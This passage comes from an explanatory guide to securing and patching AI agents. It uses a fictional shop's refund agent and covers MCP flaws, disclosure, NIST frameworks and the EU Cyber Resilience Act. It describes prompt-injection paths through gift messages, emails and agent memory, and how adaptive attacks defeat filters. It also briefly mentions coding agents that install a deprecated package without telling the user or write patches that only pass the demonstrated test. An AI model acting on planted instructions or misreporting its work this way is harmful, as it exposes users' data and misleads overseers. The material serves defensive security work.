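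| Prompt or filter change | Tell the model to ignore instructions in gift messages | Minutes to write, days to test | Only by many runs with varied attacks | Fair requests that resemble an attack |
| New or retrained model | Switch to a model that resists planted instructions better | Weeks or months, and on the provider's schedule if the shop rents | By repeating the whole test set | Any behaviour, including replies unrelated to the flaw |

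The shop keeps the permission change and adds the code change, so a mistake in one does not reopen the attack path. A better prompt is a useful extra because it reduces the number of attempted attacks that reach these two defenses.

Filters may be unreliable even when they check commands instead of English. *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называют ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes how the developers of Upsonic and Flowise, two tools for building agents, limited MCP configurations to a short list of programs. Researchers at OX Security bypassed the list by putting their own command in the arguments of a permitted program. A list of permitted arguments would have been stricter but would have blocked more legitimate uses.

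### The CNAS argument

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a reply to NIST from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that agent vulnerabilities "cannot be surgically fixed". In ordinary software, a developer can trace a fault to particular lines, change them and test the repair. An agent's behaviour comes from billions of model parameters, so its faults can't be traced this way. Its output also varies from run to run, which makes a fault harder to reproduce and a repair harder to confirm. Even after retraining, the developer can't be sure that the fix works in other contexts.

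Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences whose originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, their success rates rose above 90 per cent. This is strong evidence against relying on a filter or on training as the only repair.

The argument fits the model well but goes too far when applied to whole agent systems, as an example in the same paper shows. An agent plans to read Bob's email and reply to him, but the email contains a planted instruction that makes the model use an attacker's address as the recipient. Ordinary code then compares the address with the user's approved contacts and blocks the message. The attack fails even though the model is as easy to deceive as before, and a developer can point to the line of code that stopped it.

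The gift-message flaw is similar. The developer can't find out which parameters made the model produce the link, but she can still confirm the repair as she would in any other program, because her test with the simulated model reproduces the harmful step every time. Meta's account recovery agent had the same kind of flaw, a missing address check.

CNAS's claim holds where code cannot tell a harmful result from a good one. Hayum and colleagues give the example of a planted instruction that corrupts a written summary without breaking any rule a program could check. In the shop, an email might persuade the model that an undamaged kettle arrived cracked, and every rule would allow the refund. Removing the agent's permission to pay would prevent this, but it would also end automatic refunds. The shop can instead lower the payment limit or ask for photos, which reduces its losses but leaves the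 flaw in place. Hayum and colleagues also point out that the protection rules provide depends on how well people write them.

When a vulnerability report arrives, the developer can ask whether code could block the final action without also blocking honest customers. If so, the team can add that check and close the report as it would for any other bug. If not, the risk remains, and the team has to limit and measure it. NIST asked respondents how patching an agent differs from patching other software, but left the question off its list for those with time to answer only a few.

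### Checking the fix

A fix can miss the flaw. Zyxel, a maker of network equipment, patched its GS1900 switches. According to Help Net Security, the security company Binarly found that the patch repaired a different bug from the one attackers were using, so owners who had updated were still open to attack. The shop's developer therefore tests the repaired version with the researcher's original gift message, then with the simulated model, and then with variants that use other kinds of link.

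If the shop had changed only the prompt, 20 clean runs would have proved little. An attack that still worked in 5 per cent of runs would have about a 36 per cent chance of failing in all 20. The simulated model avoids this problem, but only for the part of the path that runs through ordinary code.

Coding agents can also write patches. Nie and colleagues describe repair agents that locate the fault, write a change and check it in a single loop. Their review found that researchers often evaluate security agents in ways that are too different to compare. The published success rates therefore can't be combined into a general figure for how reliable AI-written patches are, and a team has to check each patch itself. The review concludes that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

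An independent check is important because a patch can pass its author's test without removing the cause of the vulnerability. Suppose a coding agent receives the researcher's link, which ends in `.png`, and writes code that removes links ending in `.png`. The original attack fails and all the existing tests pass, but a link ending in `.gif` still works. The developer can catch this by running ten variants of the attack that the agent hasn't seen. She should also read the patch and ask why it works, because a patch that blocks only the demonstrated attack usually contains a detail specific to it, such as `.png`. People write patches like this too, but an agent can produce them faster than anyone can read them.

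Once the fix passes, the shop deploys it and removes releases 39 to 44 from its list of safe versions, so that a later rollback cannot bring the flaw back.

### Ruflo and memory that outlasts a patch

Patching a vulnerability does not undo what an attacker has already done with it. Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, is an open-source program that coordinates groups of agents for Claude Code and Codex. Until version 3.16.3, its standard installation exposed 233 tools, including one that ran shell commands, through an MCP bridge that required no login and accepted connections from the whole network. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) reports that an attacker could use a single web request to take control of any installation they could reach, and that the flaw (CVE-2026-59726) received the maximum severity score of 10.

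Noma Security reported the vulnerability to the maintainers on 30 June, according to its *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026). Reuven Cohen, who maintains Ruflo, released a fix within 24 hours. By default, the bridge now accepts connections only from the same machine, the command tool needs approval from server code, and the database that stores conversations requires a login. The fix changed permissions and code, so it did not depend on any model.

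The same attacker could also write to AgentDB, the store of learned patterns that Ruflo's agents read in later work. Updating the program does not delete those patterns. If the attacker had added an instruction to send a copy of every customer file to some address, the patched version would still load it. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports that the agents' behaviour may remain compromised after the patch. Noma sells protection against memory tampering, so it has a reason to stress this danger, but Cohen's release notes also describe it.

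Going through what an attacker could have taken or left behind gives the clean-up steps:

| What the attacker could do | Why the update doesn't undo it | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the API keys for AI providers | The keys work from any machine | Replace them and test that the old ones fail |
| Add patterns to memory | The new version reads the same database | Inspect the memory, or restore a copy from before the exposure |
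| Save a malicious program on the server | The update may leave extra files in place | Rebuild the container from a clean image |
| Read stored conversations | Nobody can take back a copy | Work out whose they were and tell them |

The operator first closes the exposed ports and copies the logs and memory as evidence. She cancels the old keys at once, but installs the new ones only on the rebuilt server, because a program hidden on the old server could read them too. The agents should start again only after someone has cleaned the memory.

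Inspecting memory is the slowest step. In the shop's case, the gift message could also have contained an instruction to save a note such as "include the tracking image in every reply to this customer". Suppose the agent has saved 7,200 notes since release 39. Staff can use the logs to find the 150 that come from cases with a gift message, and read those in an afternoon. But an intruder with Ruflo's level of access could have written to any part of the memory and forged the dates, so the shop would have to restore a snapshot from before the exposure and recreate later notes from records the agent can't change, such as the payment ledger.

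Cleanup needs to cover every note written until the memory is clean, including those written after the patch. For example, if an agent reads a false note on Tuesday and the patch arrives on Wednesday, the agent can still repeat the false claim in a new note on Thursday.

Session tokens, which keep users logged in, need the same treatment as keys, so the operator has to cancel every token that a vulnerable server handled. A stolen token lets its holder in without a password, so repairing the server or changing passwords may not lock the thief out. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a flaw in an MCP server that customers of the German web host Mittwald used to manage their accounts. An attacker read the tokens of customers who used the server and compromised 56 customer projects.

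### When no patch will come

Some flaws have no maintainer left to fix them, and coding agents keep installing the affected software. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* on research by Glow Labs, part of a security company. Glow Labs examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server (one its developers no longer support). In 98 per cent of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2 per cent, the user had asked for the old server by name.

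In one example, an agent asked for a GitHub server chose an old Anthropic reference server, although GitHub maintains its own. The pattern appeared in several coding tools and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with a deprecated server, so the 98 per cent figure shows where the old names come from but does not measure how often agents make this mistake.

The researchers found four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start any program on the developer's machine in place of the browser. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. Glow Labs has seen no attacks. It counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, though one developer's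 machine or an automated build can account for many downloads.

Ordinary patch management misses these servers. The agent starts them with a command that downloads and runs a package, so they don't appear in any dependency file. The four flaws also have no CVE entries for a scanner to match. Telling the agent to check first doesn't reliably help. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

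Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow names four groups that could act. Makers of coding tools could block deprecated servers, but every maker would have to do so. Model developers could update what their models know, but he considers this unlikely because of the cost. Package owners could repair the flaws, the only one of these steps that would protect people who keep using the servers. Security companies, including his own, could check what an agent is about to run.

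A shop can't wait for any of them. If the owner of `parcel-dates`, the server that gives the refund agent its delivery dates, abandons the project, the shop has these options:

- Replace it with a maintained server, after the usual checks.
- Remove the tool and let staff look up delivery dates.
- Copy the code and maintain it, which makes sense for 300 lines but rarely for 30,000.
- Keep it in a sandbox that can reach only the courier, with no keys worth stealing, until a set date.

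The last option is also the usual stopgap when a patch is only delayed. By 24 April 2026, only three of the ten flaws OX Security had reported in projects using MCP had patches, according to Хакер. OX advised blocking public access to the services and running them in a sandbox. Google likewise left Gemini CLI vulnerable to Plugin4Shell and directed its users to another product.

Some security products offer "virtual patching", in which a program in front of the faulty software blocks the attack. Help Net Security reports that one such product stops the system call that a published exploit uses to open a command shell. An exploit that takes a different route might still work, so virtual patching is only a temporary protection until the software is fixed.

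### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can know about a flaw and still use it. For a flaw in a public package, the window opens no later than publication. Suppose the refund agent uses such a package and a fix is available on the same day:

| Stage | Delay | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reads security notices once a week | 3.5 days on average | 3.5 |
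| She finds the affected release and confirms that the flaw applies | 0.5 days | 4 |
| She reads the fix, builds a new release and tests it | 1 day | 5 |
| The staged release reaches every customer | 6 days | 11 |

The company CrowdSec collects reports of attacks from about 500,000 servers. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited. They attacked 36 per cent of the flaws within a day of publication, another 27 per cent within two to seven days, and another 22 per cent within eight to 30 days. If attacks begin evenly within each period, the share attacked by day 11 is 36 + 27 + 22 × 4/23, or about 67 per cent. The same calculation shows what each improvement is worth:

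| Change | Path closes after | Exploited flaws already under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 days | 67% |
| Test in half a day | 10.5 days | 66% |
| Check notices automatically every night | 8 days | 64% |
| Release security fixes to everyone within a day | 6 days | 59% |
| Contain the flaw as soon as the developer confirms it | 4 days | 50% |
| Check every night and contain at once | 1 day | 36% |

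The staged release is the longest delay, but containment makes shortening it much less urgent. A developer who switches off the affected tool on day 4 achieves more than one who rushes the finished fix to everybody by day 6, and she can still release the fix in stages. After that, the delay most worth shortening is the week between readings of the security notices. Even a small team can realistically shorten it. James Lagermann of the security company Corelight told Zorz that he has the MCP servers he maintains checked for flaws every night and updates an affected one the next morning.

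The percentages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit, and they measure the first attack anywhere in CrowdSec's network, so the risk to any one shop is lower. Fast patching also has limits, as the remaining 36 per cent shows. Infosecurity Magazine reports that VulnCheck found attackers had used 28.96 per cent of its exploited flaws on or before the day of the CVE entry. Some of those flaws were already public through other notices, but for the rest no patching routine could have been fast enough. Only limits already in place, such as the cap on refunds, reduce the damage in those cases.

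### Is monthly patching still defensible?

Many companies install updates once a month, in line with Microsoft's Patch Tuesday releases. If the shop did this, its fix would wait an extra 15 days on average. The path would close after 26 days, by which time attackers would have started exploiting about 81 per cent of the flaws they eventually exploit.

In the third quarter of 2026, exploitation began an average of three days after disclosure, and within a week in 71 per cent of cases, according to data from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Repairs take much longer, averaging 38 days in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to figures from the security testing company Synack reported by Help Net Security.

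Attackers may be getting faster, but this is less certain. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from publication to inclusion in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025 for serious flaws. Part of that drop could be because CISA confirmed attacks sooner. VulnCheck found that the timing of exploitation was largely the same in 2025 as in 2024, although the share of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication rose. Either way, monthly patching is too slow for these flaws.

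The number of security fixes Microsoft releases each month has grown, from 206 in June to 570 in July (Harper, *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*, 2026). Microsoft released 1,413 in October (Harper, *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening*, 2026) and about 1,093 in November (myITforum, *Patching under AI pressure*, 2026). In April, analysts could trace only one published flaw directly to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding bugs with AI (Computer Weekly, *A tsunami of flaws*, 2026). By July, Microsoft had warned customers that its own use of AI agents to find flaws would mean more updates.

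Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, sees this as AI helping defenders more than attackers. That is right for the vendor, since every repaired flaw is one fewer to exploit. But customers benefit only after installing the fix, and until then the published patch also shows attackers where to look. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Pogorelec, the surge in discoveries has not led to mass exploitation so far.

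As with packages, installing every update immediately means installing malicious ones too. Help Net Security reports that an attacker took over the update system of cPGuard, a security program for web servers, and sent a malicious update to nearly 3,000 customer servers.

A monthly update date is therefore still reasonable for flaws that no outsider can reach and for updates that fix no security problem, but it isn't defensible for a flaw that strangers can reach by email and attackers already use. Separating urgent fixes from the rest becomes more important as AI discovers more flaws. If the refund agent's packages needed 30 urgent fixes a year instead of six, one would arrive about every 12 days. A developer could still handle each of these within a day, but she could not do the same for all 732 new versions.

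### Telling other people

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the developers time to fix it before publishing the details. For example, Noma reported a flaw in Ruflo on 30 June and published its account on 29 July, after checking the fix. The CVE entry appeared on 9 July, according to *ruflo MCP Bridge*, a page in a vulnerability scanner's catalogue. But the fix was public in an open-source project by 1 July, so anyone who compared the old and new code could find the flaw about eight days before users who relied on CVE alerts heard of it. Publishing the fix, the CVE entry and the clean-up instructions on the same day would have closed that gap.

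Private vulnerability reports work only if somebody answers them, and nobody at Cline did until the researcher went public. The shop can avoid this by publishing a security address that two people read and agreeing on a disclosure date with the finder in its first replies.

After fixing the gift message vulnerability, the shop tells the researcher which release contains the fix and lets him confirm that it works. It also searches its logs for replies containing external image links and finds two other customers whose purchase data went to an unknown server. It tells them what leaked and when, within any legal deadline. The shop's public notice describes the path from gift message to image link but omits the researcher's exact wording, because that text might still work on another company's agent.

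## Standards, laws and evidence for judging the work

Suppose a furniture retailer in Germany reads the shop's notice about the gift messages and still wants to license the refund agent, to run on its own servers. Its purchasing manager doesn't read code. The shop sends her a security policy, last year's audit report and a letter stating that the team "follows NIST". She has to work out what the letter commits the team to, which laws apply to the sale, and whether the team works the way the documents say.

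### NIST's framework

The letter probably refers to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of recommended practices for any kind of software. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* sorts them into four groups, which the refund agent's team could apply like this:

| Group | Aim | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization | People, processes and tools are ready for secure development | A named person answers for each release |
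| Protect the Software | Nobody can tamper with the code or read it without permission | The server loads only signed files |
| Produce Well-Secured Software | Releases contain few vulnerabilities | Colleagues review the refund service, and tests try to break it |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities | The team finds remaining flaws, fixes them and prevents similar ones | After the gift-message flaw, the team searches for other places that load outside images |

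Each SSDF practice consists of tasks, with examples of how to do them and references to more detailed standards. The framework describes results and leaves the choice of tools to the team. NIST stresses that it is not a checklist and expects teams to choose practices according to risk, cost and feasibility. A team can therefore leave out many tasks and still truthfully claim to follow the SSDF, so the manager should ask which tasks the team adopted, which it left out, and why.

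The work is split among several companies. The model provider protects the weights, the software shop maintains the scaffold, and the retailer writes its own refund policy. NIST recommends a written agreement on who is responsible for each task and how they will prove they did it. Without one, the retailer's staff might edit the policy in the prompt while the shop and the retailer each assume the other will rerun the tests.

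### What the 2024 profile adds and leaves out

SP 800-218A, a July 2024 profile by Booth and colleagues, extends the SSDF to AI models and should be used with it. The profile is for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers of those systems. President Biden's executive order on AI called for the profile, and NIST still lists it although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

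The profile extends the protection of code to data and adds tasks for protecting training data and model weights. It gives each task a priority. One of the new high-priority tasks is to monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity, which looks well judged because OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face two years later.

Some of the recommendations, though written for models, also apply to agents. Teams should record why they chose a particular model and set criteria in advance for when to stop using it or return to an earlier version. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work without it. For the retailer, this means having enough trained staff to issue refunds by hand.

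They also acknowledge that version tracking can cover the code that builds a model but cannot fully trace how data collection and training produced the final weights. They advise teams to document what their secure practices don't cover. If a supplier's documents mention no such gaps, the supplier probably hasn't looked for them.

The profile excludes deployment and operation from its scope. This is a serious omission for an agent because much of the risk arises after release, when the refund agent reads strangers' emails, saves notes and moves money. The profile recommends logging and analysing a model's inputs and outputs, but it has no separate tasks for tool permissions or agent memory, so a supplier could follow all of it and still let the agent issue unlimited refunds. It also covers only cybersecurity, leaving privacy and bias to other NIST documents.

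### The draft of version 1.2

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a December 2025 draft revision of the main framework. It adds a practice on continuous improvement, which includes revisiting past decisions to use a workaround instead of a fix.

The other new practice concerns reliable updates. Suppliers should test each release in conditions like the customer's, release it in stages and provide a way to roll it back if it fails. The draft also recommends protection against unauthorised rollbacks. Customers should preferably control when they receive an update and be able to mark the systems they consider critical. In the retailer's case, a new model could first handle refunds in one small branch while the others stayed on the old release.

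Giving customers control over updates is harder when an agent uses a model hosted by an outside provider, because the provider decides when to retire the model. A customer who postpones every update may also leave a serious flaw unfixed. The contract could let the customer delay ordinary releases by up to, say, 30 days, but let the developer apply urgent fixes at once.

NIST planned to publish the final version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but its project page, last updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final. Unless the shop can produce a later final text, the manager should treat a claim to comply with version 1.2 as a claim to comply with a draft.

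### Guidance that covers running agents

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026, by ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies, covers much of what the NIST profile leaves out. It is specific to agents and gives advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating them. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. One behaviour risk is that an agent that must keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems, through which one error can spread.

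The agencies also advise organisations to consider alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process. The retailer might use a fixed rule to refund every order that the courier reports as lost, leaving fewer cases for the agent. The guidance does not bind companies. The agencies also acknowledge that standards for agents are still immature, so following the guidance does not show that a supplier has met an established standard.

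Around the start of 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned an earlier specification into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which developed from a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of data and models. Unlike the NIST profile, it covers operation and the end of a system's life. It assigns duties to developers, to the organisations that operate AI systems and to those that control the data. One principle is to document data, models and prompts, which the refund agent's release manifest does in part. The standard covers AI systems in general, so a team still has to work out what the principles mean for a refund tool.

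NIST is planning control overlays, each of which adapts its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to one kind of system. The catalogue includes controls on access, logging and configuration. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. An overlay could, for example, specify how the existing control on least privilege applies to an agent's tools. If a supplier claims to follow the overlays, the manager should ask which document it means and when that document was published.

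| Document | Status | Intended readers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF 1.1 | Final | Software producers and buyers | Voluntary for companies, unless a contract requires it |
| SP 800-218A | Final, July 2024 | Producers of models and AI systems, and buyers | As above |
| SSDF 1.2 | Draft, December 2025 | As for version 1.1 | None as a draft |
| Five Eyes guidance | Published, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Advice |
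| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European Standard | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed, August 2025 | Organisations that use or develop AI systems | None as a proposal; US federal agencies must already use the underlying catalogue |

The last column can mislead because voluntary standards tend to gain force indirectly. The Technology Policy Institute expects courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for judging whether a company was negligent, and insurers and government buyers to adopt it too.

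### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is binding law. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It applies wherever the manufacturer is based, so a British company that sells to a German retailer has to comply.

Whether an agent falls under the act depends largely on how it reaches the customer:

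| Agent or component | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The shop's agent, for its own use on its own servers | No, because the shop doesn't supply it to anyone |
| The same agent, licensed to retailers who install it | Yes |
| A phone app whose agent runs on the developer's servers | Yes, including the server software that the app needs for its functions |
| An agent that customers use only through a website | Generally no, though other EU laws may apply |
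| An open-source MCP server that a hobbyist publishes without commercial activity | No, but a company that builds it into a product must check it |

The server part of a product counts only if the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for its design. The shop did not design the model it rents and is not responsible for its design, so the model does not count. But the shop must still take care that outside components, including the model, do not weaken its product.

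Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that a malicious actor is exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The deadlines are:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
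|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

Suppose the shop had already been selling the agent when the researcher reported the gift-message flaw. His test would not have counted as exploitation, because he had permission and no malicious aim. But staff also found two other customers whose data had gone to an unknown server. If they found this at 10:00 on a Tuesday and judged it reliable evidence of an attack, the early warning would have been due by 10:00 on Wednesday and the notification by 10:00 on Friday. The shop would also have had to inform affected users. An agent that deletes the wrong emails when no attacker is involved fits these categories less well, for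 much the same reason that it falls outside NIST's definition of an incident.

Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of each product, ship it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and document how it meets the requirements. They must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless customers will use the product for less time. A rented model may be withdrawn well before that, and the shop would then have to move the agent to a new model, test it again and supply the updated agent as part of its support. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

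These dates come from the text of the regulation that the EU published in November 2024. The EU can amend them, so a supplier should check the latest consolidated text before planning around them.

A product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal for the relevant act. If the shop relies on EN 304 223 or any other standard for this presumption, the manager should ask to see the listing.

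The act also requires a bill of materials, which must cover at least the top-level dependencies. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports a stricter baseline from the US agency CISA and its partners, who want every component listed, including indirect dependencies. If `parcel-dates` depends on a networking library that depends on a compression library, a list with only `parcel-dates` could meet the EU minimum but would fall short of the American one. The American baseline applies to AI systems but leaves AI-specific fields to separate guidance.

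### Asking for evidence

If a supplier releases a new version of its agent every two weeks, a year-old auditor's report describes the agent as it was 26 releases ago. According to Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions*, technology buyers routinely accept documents that are months or years old. The article suggests using NIST's June 2026 guidance on system plans to ask better questions, such as whether the supplier keeps a current inventory and who is responsible for each control.

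Records that the team's tools produce during normal work are harder to fake than a policy written for a buyer. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two non-profit groups, announced an updated guide in July that links practices based on the SSDF to the records that can demonstrate them. For the refund agent, the manager could use this table:

| Claim | Record that would support it | Sign that it is only paperwork |
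|---|---|---|
| "We know exactly what each release contains." | The team rebuilds last month's release while she watches, and the hashes match the manifest | Only one employee can do it, or nobody can explain the differences |
| "Nobody changes the prompt without review." | The last ten edits with their reviewers, and a hash of the prompt now in use | The approvals all date from the week before her visit |
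| "The agent can't refund more than the customer paid." | A £400 refund on a £40 order fails in a test copy, and the log shows the refusal | The limit appears only in the prompt |
| "We test for prompt injection." | Results with the number of runs, the failures and the source of the attacks | A single pass rate, and no release that ever failed |
| "We know our components." | A bill of materials that the pipeline created for the current release | A spreadsheet older than the release, with no unknown entries |
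| "We fix serious flaws within a day." | Times of the report, containment and release for the last three flaws | A policy with a deadline but no cases |
| "We would notice if the agent went wrong." | A planted test alert, with the time at which somebody acted on it | A dashboard that nobody has opened since Friday |

The rebuild deserves most of her time because it tests several claims at once. She chooses the date, so the team can't prepare a release in advance. A developer who did not work on that release starts with an empty machine, the archived files and the manifest. The draft of SSDF 1.2 by Booth and colleagues supports this kind of test, since its examples include reproducible builds and archived releases.

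The developer builds the scaffold and compares its hash with the one in the manifest. A mismatch may be harmless, for instance if the build tool writes the current time into a file, but she should be able to find and explain the difference. The prompt, tool descriptions and permission policy should match exactly. Tests with a simulated model should give the same results as before.

The real model's answers will vary. If the original release failed on 8 of 400 test emails, 6 or 11 failures in the rebuilt version would be unremarkable, but 30 would suggest that something has changed. If the provider has retired the model, the team can produce only the original logs.

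A failed rebuild may reveal that a package has vanished from its registry, that a manager edited the prompt in a web console, or that the manifest lists a model alias that now points to a different model. A successful rebuild shows that the team controls what it releases, but not that the agent is secure. The manager therefore also needs the evidence from the attempted £400 refund.

### New standards or extensions of old ones

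The comments to NIST strongly favoured extending existing frameworks. The Technology Policy Institute calls this the most common position and lists Amazon, Microsoft and the telecoms association USTelecom among its supporters. They want agents covered in the documents that security teams already use. A shop that already keeps access records for its payment system could then include the agent in the same audit.

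The case for separate standards starts from the view, held by many commenters, that agents differ in kind from both ordinary software and chatbots because they combine unpredictable output, delegated authority, lasting memory and many actions at machine speed. An auditor using a general standard might approve the refund agent's database and mail permissions separately and miss the danger of combining them.

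An extension can still cover most of these differences. For example, an overlay could require an auditor to follow data across all of an agent's tools. Extensions work less well where the old document's definitions exclude the problem. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that its incident definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST would have to change those definitions, because adding controls won't solve the problem. The digital identity guidelines need similar work, since commenters broadly agreed that they are a sound basis but incomplete for agents.

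Many respondents also have a financial interest in the answer. Established suppliers have already paid for compliance with the existing frameworks, while several identity companies want NIST to build on their designs. The Technology Policy Institute warns that whichever design NIST chooses could become the default and give its owner a lasting advantage. It doubts that any single company can currently dominate the process, because the commenters sell so many different parts of an agent system.

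A badly designed standard of either kind would hurt small developers most. Only one commenter, the App Association, directly warned that rules written for the largest cloud companies could exclude them. A second framework would probably make this worse, because a ten-person company would have to prove many of the same things twice. Extending the existing documents is therefore better, provided that NIST also revises the definitions that do not fit.

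### Whether frameworks reduce incidents

There is very little direct evidence that following any of these frameworks reduces incidents in agent systems. NIST writes that its practices "should help" to reduce vulnerabilities, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measurement. The newer guidance has also had little time to show results.

The best-known figures come from Cyber Essentials, a simpler British scheme that certifies five basic protections, including prompt updates and control of user accounts. The UK government reports that organisations with these protections make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference. The figure also doesn't show whether the protections help against agents that misuse their own permissions.

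A fair comparison would need many teams. Suppose 5 per cent of teams have a serious agent incident each year, and a framework halves this to 2.5 per cent. By the formula used earlier to compare two releases, a study would need about 900 teams with the framework and 900 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year. Researchers would also need a common definition of an agent incident, and they would have to check what each team did, because two teams that "follow the SSDF" may have chosen different tasks from it.

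Individual controls are easier to study. In experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, for example, permissions tied to the user's task stopped far more harmful tool calls than a list of allowed tools did. Such results don't show how many incidents a company will avoid, but they give the manager a better reason to trust the refund service than a letter about NIST does. If she has only one day with the team, she should spend it on the rebuild and the attempted refund.
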